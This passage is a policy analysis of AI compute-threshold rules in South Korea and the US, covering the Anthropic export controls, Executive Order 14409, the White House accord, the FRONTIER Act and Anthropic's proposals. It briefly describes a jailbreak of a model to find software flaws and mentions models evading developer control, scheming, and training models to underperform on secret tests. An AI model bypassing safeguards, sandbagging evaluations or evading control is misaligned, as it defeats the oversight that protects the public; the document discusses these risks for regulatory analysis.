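The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but a company may leave out computation that did not "substantially contribute" to an actual improvement in the system's performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define this phrase.

The omission could decide whether a system crosses the threshold. The hypothetical model from the first section used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer spent 1.5 × 10^25 of those on a training branch it later abandoned. If it could leave that branch out, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^25, and Article 32 would not apply.

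Under the draft, a company that further trains someone else's model takes on all the Article 32 duties if its "substantial modification" turns an exempt system into a covered one. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 2 × 10^25, the second would be responsible in South Korea, provided that the change was substantial and the system met the other two conditions. In California, probably neither company would be responsible.

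BSA calls this unfair because the second company may know little about the original model's training data, test results or limitations, while the original developer has no obligations. It wants the second company to be responsible only for risks that its own changes create. That limit would be more reasonable for paperwork than for safety testing, because a company can test a finished model without knowing how someone else trained it, and because nobody would have to deal with dangers already present in the original model.

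BSA also asks the ministry to say whether Article 32 applies to models or to the systems that companies build from them. One language model can run inside hundreds of products, including translation tools and chatbots. Training compute is a property of the model, so BSA argues that the duty should apply to the model. Otherwise, companies could be unsure whether each product needs its own assessment.

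### Reporting incidents

Under the draft, a company would have to report three times:

1. within 24 hours of learning of an incident, that it has happened
2. within 7 days of that report, what the company did first in response
3. within 15 days of the first report, the cause, the damage, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a repeat

The three American states require a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. South Korea's first report could be brief, but the final report would require a full investigation in little more than two weeks. BSA says this deadline may be unrealistic and could divert staff from fixing the problem.

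The draft is also unclear on whether the first 24 hours begin when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened, or confirms it. Illinois uses reasonable belief. BSA wants the period to start at confirmation, which would allow a company to delay its report by investigating slowly.

The draft defines an incident as a case where a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights has materialised because of an AI failure or a similar cause, or where public safety has suffered serious harm. Fundamental rights under South Korea's constitution include privacy, property, equality and free expression. BSA worries that companies would have to report minor errors, such as inaccurate answers, and asks for a threshold based on death, serious injury or substantial property damage.

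A threshold like that would reduce trivial reports, but it could exclude incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's law for the same reason. If the system met all three conditions in Article 32, the Korean draft could cover a similar attack on a company in South Korea, because the attack might violate property or privacy rights.

### Fines and local representatives

The maximum fine under Article 43 of the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for breaching Article 32 only if the company disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation. By comparison, a large developer that fails to register in New York will owe $20,000 after 20 days.

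The Act's duties already apply, but during the grace period the ministry will investigate and impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations. The period lasts at least a year, so it cannot end before late January 2027. In the meantime, companies can get confidential advice from a government support desk.

The Act also applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the South Korean market or users there. Those without an address or office in the country may have to appoint a local representative, as the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, warns American businesses. The decree requires one if a company meets any of several tests, including:

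- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea

The representative's tasks include submitting the results of the Article 32 work to the ministry. None of these tests depends on training compute, so a company can need a representative even if its models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Because the first test counts worldwide revenue, it can cover a large company with few South Korean customers. BSA asked the ministry to count only revenue earned in South Korea.

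### Proposals to change the Act

In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to review the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test. BSA has asked the ministry to postpone the safety notice until the group finishes, so that companies do not build procedures for rules that may soon change.

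The National Assembly is considering its own changes. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills introduced between June 22 and August 3. One, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine other members, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Depending on the criteria, the bill could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which Article 32 cannot.

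### Other countries

The UK still relies on voluntary testing agreements. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes a British code of practice for frontier AI in a table of compute threshold regimes, but describes the code as emerging and non-statutory and gives no compute figure for it. A company would not break the law by training a model with more compute than such a code specified.

Japan passed a law in 2025 that mainly promotes AI research and use. The text published by the Cabinet Office has four chapters, covering general principles, basic policies, a national AI plan and a government AI strategy headquarters. The law has no compute threshold and no penalties for developers.

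China's main binding rules for generative AI depend on what a service does and do not use training compute as a trigger. The 2023 interim measures apply to services offered to the public in China, and separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

South Korea appears to be the only country outside the EU whose national law makes developers' safety duties depend on a training compute threshold.

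## Federal review of frontier models without a compute figure

Federal officials began reviewing frontier models again in June 2026, this time without a compute threshold. An executive order of June 2 directed agencies to test how well models can hack and invited developers to share models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. In September, six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits. None of these measures puts a standing duty on developers, but the export controls on Anthropic were binding while they lasted.

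### How a model becomes covered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model". Unlike the state laws' definition of a frontier model, it includes no compute figure. Under Section 3, several agencies must develop a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

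The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. Read literally, it has the director choose the threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini understands it to mean that the director also makes the decision on each model.

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to finish this work. The benchmark is classified, so the public would not have learned where the threshold is even if the agencies had met the deadline.

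The tests cover only hacking. Biden's 2023 definition also included evading human control and helping people make biological or chemical weapons. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would be outside Trump's category, however much compute was used to train it.

### Access before release

The same section told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

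The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be some time before the public launch. Fortune (2026) describes the period less exactly, as up to 30 days before "broader release".

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This stops agencies from basing a licensing system on section 3, but it gives developers limited protection because agencies keep the powers Congress gave them in other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

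The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the government benefits from an "early look" at the security risks of powerful models. But officials get that look only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Nancy Mace had raised the same concern about Biden's reporting duty two years earlier.

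### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

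The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government's reasons came out mostly through news reports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass a model's safeguards, which might have let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

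Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a method of bypassing safeguards), which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a bypass.

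Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer at present, and that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

It is hard to judge who was right about the danger, because Lutnick's letter gave no reasons and Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor. Anthropic also objected to the process, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. That complaint is easier to accept, because a company that gets an unexplained order cannot know what it must fix.

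On June 26, Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining restrictions, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of both models to July 1, so most customers were without access for 19 days.

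### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

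He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second power fits the letter badly, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick restricted people from every foreign country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that would justify restricting Chinese or Russian users much more easily than restricting a Canadian law firm.

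A more basic problem applies to both powers. Export law covers sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner in the United States, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model's weights stay on the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code counts as an export, but giving them the version a computer runs does not, even though a skilled person can work back from that version to the source code.

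Commerce's best reply is probably that a model's answers can transfer some of its abilities to another model through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. This is a good reason to restrict a customer who is copying a model, but a weak basis for treating every conversation with a foreigner as an export.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter identified no such item, and it restricted the models rather than particular answers.

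The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was generally not an export. The old control on model weights was technically still law in June, but it would not have helped Commerce either, because Anthropic's customers never received the weights.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the controls. Lutnick withdrew them a week later, which removed the immediate harm the company had alleged.

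### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance. It also said that, at the government's request, OpenAI was first giving access to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

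About 20 partners got access to the models, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated them, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The wider release came in July.

TechSpot, citing The Information, says the White House offices for cyber policy and science policy had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the models. It also wanted to approve customers case by case, though the criteria were unclear.

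OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It had accepted the delay as the surest way to get a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI did not say that the government had ordered it to do anything, so it could probably have legally refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. Quartz reports that the staged release went beyond the voluntary framework in Trump's order. That framework was still unfinished in June, when officials limited both companies' models, and the NSA's benchmark was not yet due.

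Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against that. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products already in use.

### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page pledge. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whom the White House lists under SpaceX.

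Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, as the Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each signatory promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop models from breaking into other systems
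- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

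| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The last promise is weaker than the others because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet every December date before anyone had examined a model.

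The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the deadline as 120 days from October 4, which is February 1, 2027.

### What happens if a company withdraws

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company could therefore withdraw or miss deadlines without penalty under the accord.

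Other laws could still give the promises legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating several AI developers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. Judging by the FTC's general powers, rather than any term of the accord, a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would probably face more legal risk than one that openly withdrew.

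A large developer could also make the promises enforceable by copying them into the safety framework it publishes under California law.

The political consequences of withdrawing are harder to estimate. The same government decides on export licences, and after June every signatory knows how quickly it can act. According to the accord, it may also eventually "make sense to codify these steps", so companies that neglect a voluntary audit could make a compulsory one more likely.

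### Which federal measures are binding

| Measure | What brings a model or company within it | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director's decision, based on classified hacking tests | Binds federal agencies; developers choose whether to take part |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A letter naming the two models | Bound Anthropic from June 12; withdrawn June 30 |
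| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | None; the preview has ended |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Voluntary |

A developer can therefore train and release a model of any size without federal approval, and it can refuse to hand the model over for testing. However, Lutnick withdrew the June controls without giving up the power he claimed, so Commerce could send another letter without warning and try to use that power again.

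Federal policy is looser than the state laws in that it requires no paperwork, but harsher in that the federal government has already made one company withdraw its two newest models. California's SB 53 requires a good deal of paperwork from large developers but does not let the state take a model off the market.

### Testing capability instead of counting operations

The best argument for a capability threshold is that it depends on what a model can do, while compute is only a proxy for that. A hacking test could identify a small distilled model that is very good at cyberattacks and clear a huge model that is bad at them.

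OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol provided information about its hacking ability that the number of operations used in training could not. The company had the model look for weaknesses in Firefox and in Chromium, the software underlying the Chrome browser. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below "Critical", the company's internal threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability.

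But OpenAI limited that conclusion to "the conditions tested" and said no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A benchmark result may also fail to predict what many copies of a model can do together. Baker Botts notes that many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Keeping the NSA's tests secret has some advantages. If the agency published them, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which techniques it considers most dangerous. But with secret tests, a company cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the agency treats competitors alike. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, though Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian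 body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order tells officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the order gives a company no procedure for contesting its model's status, and under section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The lack of an appeal matters little while covered status has no compulsory consequences, but it would matter much more if Commerce began treating the NSA's decision as grounds for an export restriction.

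Officials also cannot measure an ability until the model has it, even though a developer may consult them about an unfinished model. By then the weights exist and someone could steal them. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer can apply it before training.

The largest gap is that the NSA can test only the models it knows about and can access. Trump's order provides for tests but lacks the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, so a developer that stays silent may release a model the NSA has not seen. Biden's order had such a filter, its compute threshold, but did not require any tests.

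Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce's export-control bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category of the export list. Developers would then know, before releasing a model, which abilities require a licence. The bureau would still have to show that letting a foreigner use a model is an export.

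## Preemption and proposals for a new federal threshold

As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not set a compute threshold for American developers or overridden the three state laws that use one. The leading House bill would make the states' threshold of 10^26 operations national and override their laws by stopping states from imposing most of their own safety duties on developers. Anthropic prefers a threshold of 10^25 that applies only to large companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says a 10^25 threshold would burden small ones.

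### Attempts to displace state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws before any state had a frontier law, by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's 2025 tax bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He warned that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

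Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that Wiener, SB 53's author, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling the states not to act either.

The order cannot itself override a state law. The Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and the regulations that agencies issue under those acts override conflicting state laws, but an executive order only instructs federal officials. A company that failed to publish a safety framework in California could not defend itself by citing Trump's order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid for some other reason.

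The task force could argue that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates models built elsewhere. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The task force could also argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law. But no federal statute or regulation now sets safety duties for training a large model, so a state law would have little to conflict with.

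Free speech may be a better argument, at least for a company. The state laws make developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. That reasoning could threaten the requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but it would apply less strongly to confidential incident reports. Some developers may not want to bring such a case; Anthropic, for example, supported all three state laws, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

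The order has not stopped the states. California's law still binds developers, and Illinois enacted its own law seven months after the order.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. The main obstacle is the Senate, where an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. A budget bill can pass by simple majority, but the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 tax bill even though that was a budget bill. The institute concludes that Republicans will have to offer Democrats a deal. An obvious deal would be to accept federal safety duties in return for preemption.

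### The proposals in Congress

None of these proposals is law:

| Proposal | What it would cover | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Require disclosure and set up federal testing | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Require reports and audits; allow emergency orders | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
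| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Prohibit them | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Reportedly models above 10^25 operations | Require outside evaluation; let a judge halt a model | Draft dated September 2026; no sponsor when reported in October |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

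Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the Risk Evaluation Act. According to the text on Congress.wiki, its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. The risks it covers include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of a covered system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the 10^26 figure would be almost as hard to change as California's.

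In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that works on extinction risk from AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for stronger controls but has a few small reservations.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the superintelligence ban. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine.

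### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published with four colleagues in June 2026. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this preemption could displace all three frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

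In July the same six members, three from each party, introduced the frontier safety part separately as H.R. 9925, listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards 10^26, as the state laws do. It then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates:

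| Tier | Size test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

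The spending test would cover some companies that the states' upper tier misses. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI is not a large frontier developer in California, but would be one under this bill. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside both upper tiers, however much it spent.

The auditor would check whether a company has followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This second test is more demanding than anything in the three state laws. It is also hard to apply, since the verifier would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths.

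The bill defines a critical incident more broadly than California does. It would include the theft of a model's weights, and a loss of control even if it hurt nobody. A developer would therefore have to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, provided the models involved were above 10^26. Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, whereas the states can fine only large frontier developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and could then sue under the federal act.

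### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

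A developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. But courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could therefore lose its main product for more than a month before a judge looked at the facts.

This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule seems to be a response to cases such as Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, but it might not prevent another letter like it. That letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so Commerce could argue it was acting on different grounds.

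### A threshold that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the 10^26 figure at least every two years and could raise it by regulation but not lower it.

The bill requires the official to take account of better algorithms. However, if a dangerous model needed only 5 × 10^25 operations in 2029, the official could report the problem but not fix it. The bill has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. An emergency order could cover a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger model named in the order, but only after the Secretary had acted against the larger model.

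### What the states would lose

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the preemption clause "matches" the functions the act takes over, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three preempted areas.

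The federal duties and the limit on the states match much less closely in which models they cover. The duties begin above 10^26 operations, while the limit has no compute figure and protects anyone who builds an AI model. For example, a state could not require incident reports from the developer of a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations, even though the federal act would not require them either. A state also could not set its own threshold at 10^25 operations.

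It is also unclear whether the clause would end the existing state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". California could argue that SB 53's duties were not new because they were already in force. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but courts would start with the text of the act.

The timing could also leave a gap in enforcement. The federal duties to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register would begin a year after enactment at the earliest, but the preemption clause has no delay. If the sponsors' reading prevailed, California might have to stop enforcing safety frameworks about a year before the federal government began. The June draft would have limited the states for three years, whereas this narrower clause has no end date.

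### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that meet both of these conditions:

- they develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

Anthropic says the scope reflects its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but it does not show how it arrived at 10^25. It expects the compute needed may fall and suggests lawmakers might later add a capability threshold.

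The framework accepts preemption only if Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, federal law should displace state law only on the safety functions it covers, and complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it, citing Politico. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

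The judge could do so only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* also reports the requirement for a judge's approval. Requiring approval gives companies more protection than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary could act first, but it could also delay action in an emergency.

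The draft bill would override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its June framework, which suggests that the bill uses the same compute and size tests.

### Amodei's five rules

Amodei went further on November 30 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five rules he proposes for frontier companies:

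- assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents
- submit models to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release
- give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work
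- do not train or release models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match

Amodei prefers the last rule to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, and the essay gives no figures for them. Anthropic itself plans to try a shorter waiting period of 14 days, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site. Amodei also welcomed the White House accord, but argued that a single company could endanger the public by dropping its voluntary promises.

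The essay says that federal law should set a minimum and let states demand more. This is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that overrides California's law. The June framework allowed for preemption by a strong enough federal law, so Anthropic may think its draft qualifies. But if Congress followed the essay, California could keep its stricter rules however strong the federal law was.

### Whether 10^25 would burden small companies

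Sacks replied the same day. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore cover much weaker ones, and that small developers would struggle more than large ones to pay for compliance. In a post quoted by OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, he added that a start-up that fine-tunes a published model of 10^25 operations "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He called the proposal obvious regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic was using regulation to hold back its competitors.

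This would be a strong objection to a threshold based on compute alone. Many start-ups can afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $12.5 million at 2024 chip prices and the speed Meta reached.

But Anthropic's published proposal has a size test as well. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt whether it trained a model with 10^26 operations itself or fine-tuned someone else's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the framework, repeats that the rules should apply only to developers above the revenue or spending limit. As published, the proposal would not do to small companies what Sacks described. However, he was attacking what he said Anthropic's lobbyists were seeking in Congress, and a bill could drop the size test before it passed.

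His point about fine-tuning is stronger for big companies in other industries. A bank might spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and adapt a large published model for its own use. The framework does not specify whether that would make the bank the model's developer. A rule like the EU's one-third test for modifications would settle most such cases.

For large AI companies, the lower threshold would mainly cover more of their smaller models. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a run of 10^26 operations, so most companies above the size limit could exceed either threshold. The extra paperwork would be limited. Anthropic would require a new system card only if a model was materially more capable in one of the listed risk areas than anything the company had already released, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Companies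 that sell in Europe already have to track which models exceed 10^25.

The competition argument is strongest for companies just above the size limit. A developer that spends $1.1 billion a year would face many of the same fixed costs as Anthropic, with less money to cover them. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it reserves its most expensive duty for companies that spend at least $10 billion over three years.

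Sacks's comparison with leading models also applies to the 10^26 threshold, which is a tenth of his figure for them. A threshold must be somewhat below the compute used for leading models if the law is to cover models slightly behind them, which can still be dangerous. A threshold of 10^27 would exempt a model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations even if it was as good at hacking as one above the threshold.

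### Critics who want stronger rules

Other critics think Anthropic is asking for too little. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

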